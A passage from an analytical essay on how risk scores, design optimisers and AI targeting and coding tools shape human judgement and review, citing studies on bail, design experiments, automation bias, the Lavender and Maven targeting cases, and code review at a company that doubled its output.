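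Bail decisions show what can go wrong without a rule. Esthappan cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became more likely to override risk scores with harsher decisions after a well-publicised event, such as the arrest of another released defendant for a violent crime. The news gave the judges almost no information about the person in front of them. Such decisions are a reason not to treat unaided judgement as the neutral starting point and every move away from it as a distortion.

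Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using bail records from New York City. They estimated that ranking defendants by predicted risk could cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to about 40% without increasing crime. They also estimated that a court could make such gains while reducing racial disparities. If these estimates are right, judges were jailing many low-risk people and releasing many high-risk ones, and a judge who gives more weight to risk is correcting a mistake.

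The strength of this argument depends on whether the decision has one agreed outcome. Suppose a court wants to text the 500 defendants most likely to forget a hearing. A text costs almost nothing and restricts nobody's liberty, so the best selection is the most accurate one. If the score predicts who will forget better than staff do, staff who follow their instincts instead are making a mistake, and a tool that changes their minds improves the decision.

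Detention has several goals, and Kleinberg and colleagues address two of them. They hold either the number of people in jail or the amount of crime fixed, so they don't have to decide how much crime is worth how much liberty. A better ranking of defendants by risk improves one without worsening the other, so people who disagree about that trade-off could all accept it.

A ranking by risk still leaves out every reason for leniency except low risk. In Virginia, young defendants got high scores because young people reoffend more often, and Pruss notes that their sentences would have grown longer if judges had followed the tool. A judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old, or has more to lose from prison. The judges who were lenient with young defendants made a mistake if predicted risk is all that matters, but more accurate predictions can't settle whether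 other reasons should matter too.

Experts can sometimes improve on a risk score's prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault caused some calls to show the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, so they had other evidence to check the score against.

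Green and Chen's results support the objection for defendants but count against it for loans. When participants gave risk more weight, their detention decisions matched the outcomes more often and they detained fewer people needlessly. The racial gap also widened, so whether this was a correction depends on how much that gap matters. With loans, the added caution made decisions less accurate and denied help to more people who would have repaid, which was worse for both prediction and fairness, provided participants had really taken in the score.

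Green and Chen asked participants afterwards how far such decisions should depend on risk. In both settings, those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't, even though they had apparently given it more weight. Most of them probably didn't know they had given it more weight. This is some evidence against the defence that participants had learned to take risk seriously and would stand by their choices. Green and Chen didn't show participants their own decisions and ask whether they wanted to change any, which would have been a more direct test.

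## What experiments with design tools show about exploration and judgement

A judge with a risk score usually chooses between a few fixed options. Designers also use software to create the options, as the depot manager does, and their briefs often include goals the tool doesn't measure, such as appearance. Experiments with design tools have produced conflicting results. People in one experiment felt that the software had taken over their work, while people in another reported that it had freed them to think about how the design looked.

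### How a design-exploration tool works

Suppose an architect is designing a glass roof for an atrium. The architect describes the roof by parameters, such as height, curvature and beam spacing, and sets a range for each. Every combination of values is a different roof, so a handful of parameters can describe millions of designs. A simulator computes how a roof would perform, for example how much daylight it lets in, and an optimiser decides which roofs to simulate next. The software displays the results as a gallery of images or a chart of scores, often with the Pareto front marked. The architect then picks a roof, or changes the model and runs the search again.

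In *Optimization in Parametric Design Thinking*, Bunt, Berdanier and Brown (2024) set 19 building designers a task of this kind. The designers had to consider the atrium's appearance and two of three performance goals: daylight, solar radiation and structural stiffness. As the optimiser ran, models of the roofs it was testing appeared on the screen in quick succession, and the designers could stop it at any time. Bunt and colleagues warn that an optimiser can reject a design with qualities the designer would have recognised as valuable.

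*A Framework to Study Human-AI Collaborative Design Space Exploration* (Viros-i-Martin and Selva, 2021) treats learning about the problem as a goal in its own right, alongside finding a good design. It describes a loop in which people formulate the problem, search, analyse the results, and then either decide or reformulate. It also cites two studies at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which concluded that in early mission design this learning matters at least as much as finding the best designs. Designers who work this way keep reconsidering the problem, a habit that automated route planning discourages at the depot.

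When each test is slow, for example because a person has to try the design, the software can't afford to test thousands. Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing a small number of informative tests:

1. The software picks a few designs at random, and someone tests them.
2. The software fits a statistical model to the results. For every untested design, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is larger for designs unlike any tested so far.
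3. The software chooses the next design to test, favouring high predictions and high uncertainty.
4. Someone tests that design, and the software updates the model and returns to step 3.

A simple rule for step 3 is to choose the design *x* with the highest value of

μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*),

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty and κ sets how adventurous the search is. Suppose one design has a predicted score of 7 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has 6 with an uncertainty of 3. With κ = 1 the totals are 8 and 9, so the software tests the second design even though it will probably score lower. When there are two measured goals, the software can instead choose the design that it expects to push the Pareto front outwards the most.

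This leads the software to explore unusual designs, but only for what they might reveal about the measured goals. It will test a strange roof because the roof's stiffness is uncertain, but never because the roof might be beautiful.

### Designers guided by an optimiser

Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, asked 40 novice designers to improve a way of touching distant objects in virtual reality. The virtual hand follows the real hand near the body, but moves further than the real hand once the arm stretches past a threshold. If *r* is the real hand's distance from the shoulder and *D* is the threshold, the virtual hand's distance beyond that point is

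*r* + *k*(*r* − *D*)².

The designers had to find good values for *D* and *k*, and for the timing and strength of a vibration that signalled contact. Their two goals were to let users reach targets quickly and to keep them from overshooting.

Half the designers moved the sliders themselves. They could try out a design informally, then test it formally by reaching for 36 targets. The other half tested 40 designs proposed by a Bayesian optimiser, the first ten of which were random. They then chose three final designs from the Pareto front, which contained 3.3 designs on average.

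| | Designers on their own | Designers guided by the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tried | 271 | 40 |
| Designs tested formally | 12.5 | 40 |
| Time spent | 52 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Overshoot with the final designs | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Time to reach a target with the final designs | 1.12 seconds | 1.19 seconds |
| Effort score | 24.9 | 13.7 |
| Score for being able to express themselves | 44.9 | 23.0 |

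The guided designers tried far fewer designs but covered about 1.5 times as much of the design space. Chan and colleagues measured this by dividing the space into equal boxes and counting how many each person visited. People working alone made many small adjustments around one idea. One was dissatisfied with the result but reluctant to start again, because that would be "another long investment".

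The guided group's final designs were significantly more accurate, while the small difference in speed could be due to chance. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from practice, because participants tested their own final designs, and by then the guided group had reached for 1,440 targets in formal tests, compared with about 450 for the unguided designers. The unguided designers also practised during their informal trials, so it's hard to say how much more practice the guided group had.

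Guided designers reported less effort, but they also felt much less in charge and had less sense that the designs were their own. One wanted to change the timing of the vibration but had no way to ask for it. Two thought the AI should take responsibility for the outcome because it had taken the lead. Even so, the guided group was about as satisfied with its designs, and as confident in them, as the other group.

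Chan and colleagues scored the designs only on speed and accuracy, which were also the optimiser's two objectives. They didn't ask anyone to rate whether the virtual hand felt natural or was pleasant to use. Losing control was a real drawback for the designers, but it doesn't show whether their designs were worse in some way that the scores missed. A guided designer who cared about how the hand felt could do little about it, because there were only about three designs left to choose from. The guided group spent about two minutes on that final choice, after 76 minutes of testing.

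Designers working without the optimiser didn't show balanced judgement either. Chan and colleagues found that they concentrated on speed at the expense of accuracy, and one admitted to doing so. They neglected accuracy even though it was measured, clearly included in the brief and plotted on its own axis.

### Handing over the numeric goal

The best evidence that a tool can help people pursue a goal it doesn't measure comes from *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives in generative design* (Saadi, Chong and Yang, 2024). Its 34 participants pursued a numeric goal and an aesthetic one, with and without a generative design tool, which produces designs to meet targets the user enters. The designs made with the tool varied more in appearance and covered more of the range of possible results. Participants said they could focus on the aesthetic goal because they had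 left the numeric one to the tool.

This supports the optimistic argument that fast search leaves people more time for unmeasured goals.

The evidence has two gaps, however. Designs can vary widely in appearance without any looking good, so greater variety doesn't show that the tool made them look better. People can also be wrong about what influenced them, as Green and Chen's participants apparently were.

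*Generative Design Tools* (Saadi, 2024), a doctoral thesis that also covers the experiment, reports that the designs people made without the tool scored higher on the numeric goal. We would expect the opposite if the tool had led people to sacrifice looks for a better score. Perhaps people using the tool accepted a lower score for a design whose looks they preferred, or perhaps they didn't get the best out of the tool. Independent ratings of the designs' appearance would help to distinguish these explanations.

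Experienced designers seem to find ways to influence a design's appearance even when the tool has no setting for it. Saadi interviewed six who used commercial tools at work. They kept changing the inputs and rerunning the tool until they were happy with both the engineering performance and the styling. *Observations on the implications of generative design tools on design process* reports that experts and novices used the tools in noticeably different ways, and that designers' subjective choices about inputs could lead to different outcomes.

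The atrium designers also used their optimisers flexibly. Bunt and colleagues recorded the designers' screens and eye movements, and found that they sometimes reviewed the results and edited the design, sometimes reviewed them and changed nothing, and sometimes ran the optimiser without looking at its performance feedback. A designer who ignores the scores may still get ideas from the shapes that appear during the search.

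Seeing alternatives may therefore be useful in itself. *Does mapping elites illuminate search spaces?* (Walton, Evans and colleagues, 2024) studied a public website where people designed simple virtual cars to travel as far as possible in 30 seconds. The software suggested designs using MAP-Elites, which groups designs by a trait, such as average wheel size, and keeps the best one found in each group. The suggestions can then include both a good car with large wheels and a good car with small ones.

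Across 808 sessions and a laboratory study with 12 people, Walton and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the MAP-Elites suggestions helped the design process more than a random selection of earlier cars. Offering both seemed to work best. People who looked at the MAP-Elites suggestions were more engaged and ended up with better cars, but on the public website this may be because the keenest users opened more of the menus. The study judged cars by how far they travelled, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions also helped people pursue goals of their own.

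### What counted as the best drone?

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, tested whether pictures help people choose among AI-generated designs. They recruited 156 students, 29 of them drone pilots or hobbyists and the rest from an engineering course. Each student considered three briefs, with 2, 8 and 16 drones to choose from. For each brief, they chose once from 3D images, once from performance figures and once from both.

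Students picked the "optimal" drone most often when they saw only the figures. In the two-drone problem, 155 of the 156 students chose the better-scoring drone from the figures alone. That drone had an unusual shape, and 55 of the 155 switched to the more conventional one when the image appeared beside the figures.

At first sight, this suggests that appearance distorts judgement and numbers correct it. But that depends on how Xu and colleagues defined "optimal". They used a formula called TOPSIS, which compares each drone with an imaginary ideal that has the best value on every measure and an imaginary worst that has the poorest. If d⁺ is a drone's distance from the ideal and d⁻ its distance from the worst, its score is

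d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻).

A drone at a distance of 0.2 from the ideal and 0.6 from the worst scores 0.75. Xu and colleagues gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. Effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so lifting power counted roughly twice. They adopted this scoring method after collecting the data. Under their earlier method, the hobbyists' results for 8 and 16 drones had differed drastically.

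The formula also left out part of one brief, which asked for a drone to help a fire department monitor wildfires. The drone had to hover for a long time, carry at least 10 kg, climb quickly and stay steady in a cross-wind, but steadiness in wind isn't among the four measures. A student who chose a symmetrical drone because it looked more stable would have been following the brief, but could have received no credit for the choice.

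Some students reasoned that symmetrical drones would be easier to manufacture or maintain, and one doubted that the drone with the best statistics would "actually work in real life". Xu and colleagues had asked the students to use their engineering knowledge. They acknowledge that the images may have conveyed information that the simulator missed, such as how easy a drone would be to service, but also that the students may simply have been attached to familiar shapes. Nobody built and flew the drones, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

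In either case, the images outweighed the numbers for about a third of the students, who abandoned the option with better figures once they saw what it looked like. In the experiments on quantification fixation, by contrast, people gave more weight to whichever attribute was expressed as a number. An image of a whole drone may be more persuasive than a row of stars showing a hotel's rating, because people can use the image to imagine the drone working.

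Xu and colleagues suggest that tools could help designers avoid bias by showing the figures first and the images later. This is sensible if the figures cover everything that matters, but if they leave out steadiness, for example, designers might discard the steadiest drone before seeing its image.

The students also chose less accurately from 8 or 16 drones than from 2. Some of that decline would be expected by chance, since a random guess is right half the time with two options and about 6% with 16. The briefs differed too, so this result is weak evidence of how the length of a list affects judgement.

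### Turning a designer's taste into a score

Another approach is to include the designer's taste in the formula. Fernandes Junior, Langerak and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Multi-Source Feedback in Computational Design*, built Muse, a tool that fits a separate model to each source of feedback and then combines them. With a designer and a simulator, it searches for the design with the highest value of

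α₁μ₁(*x*) + α₂μ₂(*x*),

where μ₁ is the model's estimate of how much the designer would like design *x*, μ₂ is its estimate of the simulator's score, and the weights α₁ and α₂ are adjustable.

The designer never has to define good taste or give it marks out of ten. Muse shows several designs, the designer picks one, and the software works backwards to a hidden score *g* for each design. It assumes that the chance of picking design *i* is

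e^(gᵢ) / (sum of e^(gⱼ) over all the designs shown).

If one of two designs scores a point higher, this formula gives it a 73% chance of being picked. The software fits scores that make the designer's actual choices likely, while giving similar designs similar scores. These scores provide a measure of a goal that previously had none, as far as the adjustable parameters can express it.

In a user study, 15 designers each made two charts, one of theme park attendance and one of Paralympic competitors. For one chart, the optimiser learned only from the designer's choices. For the other, it also used Chartist, a simulator that predicts where people look when reading a chart.

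Fernandes Junior and colleagues also ran the optimiser with Chartist alone. The resulting charts often ignored the colours in the brief and placed the bars very close together, because the simulator rewarded only ease of reading. No designer took part in those runs, so they illustrate the effects of an incomplete formula rather than how a tool changes people's judgement.

The designers' ratings didn't differ significantly between the two versions, and Fernandes Junior and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the charts. In interviews, most designers valued the simulator, often because it gave them confidence, but many didn't fully understand what it measured. Gaining confidence from a score they don't understand could make designers less likely to notice what it omits, although the study didn't test this.

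A smaller demonstration involved an on-off switch for a language-learning app. A student with design experience wanted a flat, greenish switch with a large round knob. When the optimiser used only the student's choices, it produced that switch. When it used only an established formula for visual appeal, the switch had colours the student didn't want, because the formula gave higher scores to a different palette. Combining the two produced a compromise between the student's preferred shape and the formula's higher-scoring colours. Each setup had only one run, so this is an illustration rather than a test. It still shows the risk of assuming that a score for visual appeal measures beauty. The formula was built to predict what people in general find attractive, and this student wanted something else.

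### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from who controlled the objective. Chan and colleagues fixed the goals and parameters in advance, and their guided designers could only test the designs the optimiser proposed and choose at the end. The atrium designers could choose their algorithm, select two of the performance goals and edit the model between runs. The guided designers had less control, so it isn't surprising that they felt less in charge. Chan and colleagues propose letting designers steer the search with half-formed ideas, or ignore the optimiser's proposals unless they want help.

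The depot manager is more like a guided designer than an architect with an editable model, because the analyst set the formula months ago. The manager can reject a plan but has no easy way to enter the reasons into the software.

The brief also matters. Saadi and colleagues explicitly gave participants an aesthetic goal, so those with attention to spare knew where to direct it. The virtual reality task had no such goal. At work, the instructions may also omit a goal that the software does not measure. If nobody has asked the depot manager to consider fairness, the manager may spend the time saved by the software on other work, such as answering e-mails.

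Finally, the researchers scored different things. Chan and colleagues scored the two measured goals, while Saadi and colleagues looked at the variety of the designs' appearance as well as their numeric performance. Xu and colleagues scored agreement with a formula, so they counted any departure from it as an error, whatever the reason. Even if all these results are correct, we can't tell from them whether people who use a tool end up with designs that serve the unmeasured goal better or worse.

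A more direct experiment would give designers a numeric goal and an aesthetic one, and randomly assign some of them to use an optimiser. Judges would rate the designs' appearance without knowing which group had produced them. A few days later, the designers would look again at the options they had rejected and say whether they stood by their choices. Researchers could also vary the brief by mentioning appearance to only half of each group.

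### Creating and deciding

Design combines creating options with choosing among them, and AI may help more with one than the other. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of more than 100 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores.

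On average, combinations of a person and an AI performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), equivalent to 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Combinations did better than either alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations often fell short in making decisions but showed much more potential in creative work.

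A plausible reason is that someone choosing between two answers can only accept or override an AI system's choice, while someone creating a design can keep the useful parts of a suggestion and change the rest. If the system is usually right, overriding it will usually make the decision worse.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents did most of the work of finding and reading the studies. People with AI help did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

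The update complicates the contrast between creating and deciding. AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally on creation tasks. People gained most from AI help where the AI was stronger, so it can improve their decisions considerably, but they would often have scored higher still by leaving the task to the AI.

Combinations also did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This fits what Saadi's participants said about delegating the numeric goal. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The update also covers only generative AI and so excludes tools such as the Bayesian optimiser in Chan's experiment.

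All these comparisons need a score. For a task such as diagnosing a disease from a scan, the score may capture nearly everything that matters, so a person who lowers it has probably made a mistake. At the depot, the score captures much less. A manager who chose plan D over the software's plan B to share out the tower blocks would get a worse total. A meta-analysis that used those totals would count the manager's decision as a failure of human-AI teamwork, even if every driver thought it was right.

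## What happens to human review when output grows

A manager who chooses plan D over plan B first has to notice who gets the tower blocks, and noticing takes time. Planning software can produce more plans without adding a minute to the manager's day. If a reviewer has H minutes and the tool delivers N items, the time available for each is

t = H / N.

Suppose the manager has an hour each morning to approve plans. Reading a plan's distance and late deliveries takes 30 seconds, because both are on the screen. Checking that no van leaves before the warehouse opens takes 2 minutes. Finding out who had the tower blocks last week and ringing a driver who might object takes 10 minutes. With one plan for each of four depots, the manager has 15 minutes per plan and can do all of this. If the software replans whenever orders change and 15 plans arrive in a morning, the manager has 4 minutes for each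 and will probably drop the phone call. With 60 plans, the manager only has time to read the figures.

The manager drops the phone call first because it takes longest and the answer isn't on the screen. The manager could instead check four of the 60 plans fully and approve the other 56 at a glance. If one plan in ten is badly unfair, about six of the 60 will be, and fully checking four at random will catch 0.4 of them on average. The manager caught just as many when there were only four plans, but now more than five get through instead of none.

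The firm can hire more reviewers or automate some checks. Automating the warehouse check would save 2 minutes a plan, but the call would remain, because the software has no record of what the drivers consider fair. Automated checking therefore mostly protects goals that are already measured. But many of the 60 plans may be small revisions of plans the manager has already approved, and those don't need another call.

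### Automation bias

Automation bias can also stop people from checking, because they trust the tool's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* traces the term to 1996 work by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In a simulator experiment on in-flight icing by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that radiologists missed cancers when a computer aid gave them incorrect output.

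Early research of this kind often found that wrong recommendations did more harm than right ones did good. Let r be the share of recommendations that are right, b the average benefit of a right one and h the average harm of a wrong one. The tool's net benefit per case is then

rb − (1 − r)h.

A tool that is right 95% of the time still does more harm than good if h is more than 19 times b.

Many tools have become much more accurate since those experiments, and researchers now pay more attention to the opposite error. In-Mind cites a study of lung-cancer scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system about 80%. If the radiologists override such a system whenever they disagree with it, they will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues examined this problem in a 2025 paper on why highly reliable decision support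 often leads to suboptimal performance. Meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues reached similar conclusions.

Both errors happen because the reviewer can't tell which recommendations are wrong. The child-welfare staff whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied were better able to tell, because they could check the score against other evidence. Such checks take time, so growing output can make both errors more likely.

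A reviewer may approve a recommendation quickly because they trust the tool or because they have no time to check it. An experimenter could separate these causes by planting wrong recommendations and giving some reviewers a minute per item and others an hour. If the reviewers with an hour still approved the errors, lack of time couldn't explain it. Nobody has published a test like this for the military tools that dominate recent discussion of automation bias, so the evidence on them is mostly interviews and leaks.

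### Layton's argument about attrition

Armies collect more data than people can read, which is partly why they want decision-support tools. A 2024 UK government paper by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle argues that data arrives too fast and in too large a quantity for a commander to make informed decisions unaided. If so, people may have to choose between reviewing the tool's output hurriedly and leaving most of the data unreviewed.

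Peter Layton, an associate fellow at the defence think tank RUSI, is more concerned with how the tools affect the kind of war an army fights. His *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (RUSI, 2025) starts from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who described war as the use of force to make an enemy do our will. Progress towards that goal is unmeasured, because no sensor shows how close an enemy government is to giving up.

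Layton contrasts manoeuvre warfare with positional warfare. Manoeuvre warfare aims to surprise enemy commanders so badly that they panic and lose the will to resist, which requires judging what those commanders expect. Positional warfare puts forces where the enemy has to attack at a disadvantage, then destroys people and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them. Because software can count and model those losses, Layton expects teams of people and AI to drift towards positional warfare, probably without meaning to, and expects stalemate if both sides use such tools.

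Layton gives a tentative example from Ukraine. In 2023 the Ukrainian army made growing use of Delta, a system that combines battlefield information from many sources, and the war became more positional. Layton calls a causal link "conceivable, but unprovable". Minefields, fortified lines and drones made it hard to advance that year, and no similar army was fighting the same war without Delta to compare with. Even if Delta did favour defence, that may have suited an outnumbered army, and Layton credits such systems with offsetting some of Russia's advantage in numbers.

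The general argument is plausible but incomplete. Software can also measure things that help with manoeuvre, such as gaps in an enemy line or the position of reserves. Layton needs to show that these tools lead commanders to give less weight to the enemy's will, and the war in Ukraine can't show that.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza gives more detail about how people reviewed a tool's output. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes two of the tools the Israeli military used. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and the Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack. The main account of Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed Israeli intelligence officers for the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. Fortune (2024) summarised his findings, reporting that Lavender had listed up to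 37,000 people with an accuracy of about 90%. If that accuracy held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were listed wrongly.

According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army didn't require officers to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had marked someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he or she normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was a man. The depot manager, who has a minute per plan, also keeps the quickest check and drops the ones that need context.

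The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. The Conversation reports their reply that intelligence officers must examine each target independently, but also cites an officer who said that human review of every target wasn't feasible. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that both sides agree the machine does the initial screening, but differ over how much checking follows. Lavender's list could have been a reasonable starting point if enough people had investigated each name.

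According to Layton, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. That figure covers the whole campaign, not just Lavender. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, reports that the military credited the Gospel with helping to select many of its targets. So we can't conclude that officers spent 20 seconds on each of the 15,000.

The figure does help to estimate how much time proper review would have taken. At half an hour each, reviewing 430 targets a day would take 215 hours, the work of about 27 people on eight-hour shifts. Qualified people may have been scarce, but 27 is a small number for an army. If reviews were as short as the sources say, the tool's speed didn't make that inevitable, because somebody decided how many people to assign and how many strikes to approve.

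Layton thinks the officers showed automation bias and a bias towards action, and that these may have pushed the IDF towards attrition. Foot soldiers dominated the lists because they were easier to find than senior commanders, although commanders mattered more strategically. The way the tools rank people could partly explain this. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* describes ranking people by how likely they are to be affiliated with militant organisations. A junior fighter can get the same score as a commander under such a system, just as the depot's formula gives a fair plan and an unfair one the same total.

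But the leadership may have wanted attrition anyway. The same article quotes IDF spokesperson Daniel Hagari saying early in the war that the emphasis was "on what causes maximum damage". If commanders had already chosen that aim, the tools helped them pursue it rather than distorting their judgement. To tell the difference, we would need to know which targets the same commanders would have picked with the same intelligence and more time.

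### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources for planning and targeting. The fullest account of one strike that day, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), draws on interviews with officials involved in a Pentagon investigation. The officials said that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

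Two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the American targeting database still classified it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show walls had separated it from the base by about 2017, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

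Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon teams that worked on preventing civilian harm. At Central Command, which carried out the strike, the team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school. If each target took 15 minutes to review, one person would need about 31 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, while ten people would need just over three.

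Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

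The staff's expectation resembles automation bias, since they apparently left a check to software that wasn't doing it. But people with automation bias follow a recommendation despite contrary evidence, and here the contrary evidence was in a separate system that the staff may never have opened.

The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings on the Minab school strike by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), so the account depends on anonymous officials. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently chose the school, and that Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, says people kept the final authority. Nobody knows whether a civilian-harm review would have caught the error, and staff working from the same database without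 Maven might have made it too. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from unchecked false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing military tasks.

An outdated record counts as an inaccuracy under the test for distortion, as does the old map that sends vans into roadworks. Minab is therefore better evidence of the effects of reduced checking than of metrics displacing other goals.

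The war as a whole is closer to what Layton had in mind. The number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". This fits Layton's argument, but O'Connor also compares Cooper's problem to remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven. American commanders may be in the habit of counting targets, and if so, the software lets them do it faster.

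### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies' records of human review are much better than those armies release. A developer who wants to change shared code usually submits a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and then approve or reject. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI, and the company met it in ten months.

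| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They are more confident that AI increased output than they are about the size of the increase.

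The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If every reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of changes, the share with a comment would have fallen from 39% to about 19%. It fell to 21%, and the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number grew about ninefold.

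Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. This pattern points to lack of time rather than automation bias. The comparison is imperfect because the label wasn't assigned at random and about 90% of changes carried it by the end.

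Research on public code also gives mixed evidence on whether people accept AI's work without checking it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a 2026 study of popular repositories, found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests written by AI agents. But *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found no explicit review for 75% of human-written pull requests, compared with 58% of those from agents. Maintainers can also read a change without leaving a record. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones. More comments don't necessarily mean more independent checking, though. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which the people involved were often directing the agent instead of reviewing its code themselves.

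### What reversions can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reversions, which undo an earlier change, didn't rise as a share of pull requests as human review thinned. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. Both findings are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They are also consistent with a more favourable reading of the review figures, in which much of the old human review added little and the automated reviewers replaced the useful part.

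But a change gets reverted only if somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Code can run perfectly and still be hard for the next engineer to understand, or add a feature that customers don't need. He and colleagues warn that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability. The reversion rate is therefore some evidence of whether reviewers' judgement was needed to keep the software running, but very little evidence of whether they still exercised it on anything else.

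The company's target, the number of merged pull requests, had the same limitation. It reflected the increase in output but not the decrease in the share of it that people read. Developers don't appear to have gamed the target by splitting their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

### From written code to released software

Reviewers can also keep to their standard and let a queue build up. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged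 versions meant for users) rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

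y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where x is the amount of code, h the human effort at the next stage and y what comes out. If all three start at 1 and h stays there, doubling x raises y by 21%. Even unlimited code can't raise y by more than 26%.

The 30% may partly reflect human judgement that is still working, because people who approved everything would presumably have released more. But releases would also lag if good changes were waiting for a reviewer, or if developers packed more changes into each release, so we can't tell from the number of releases how much of the lag comes from careful rejection.

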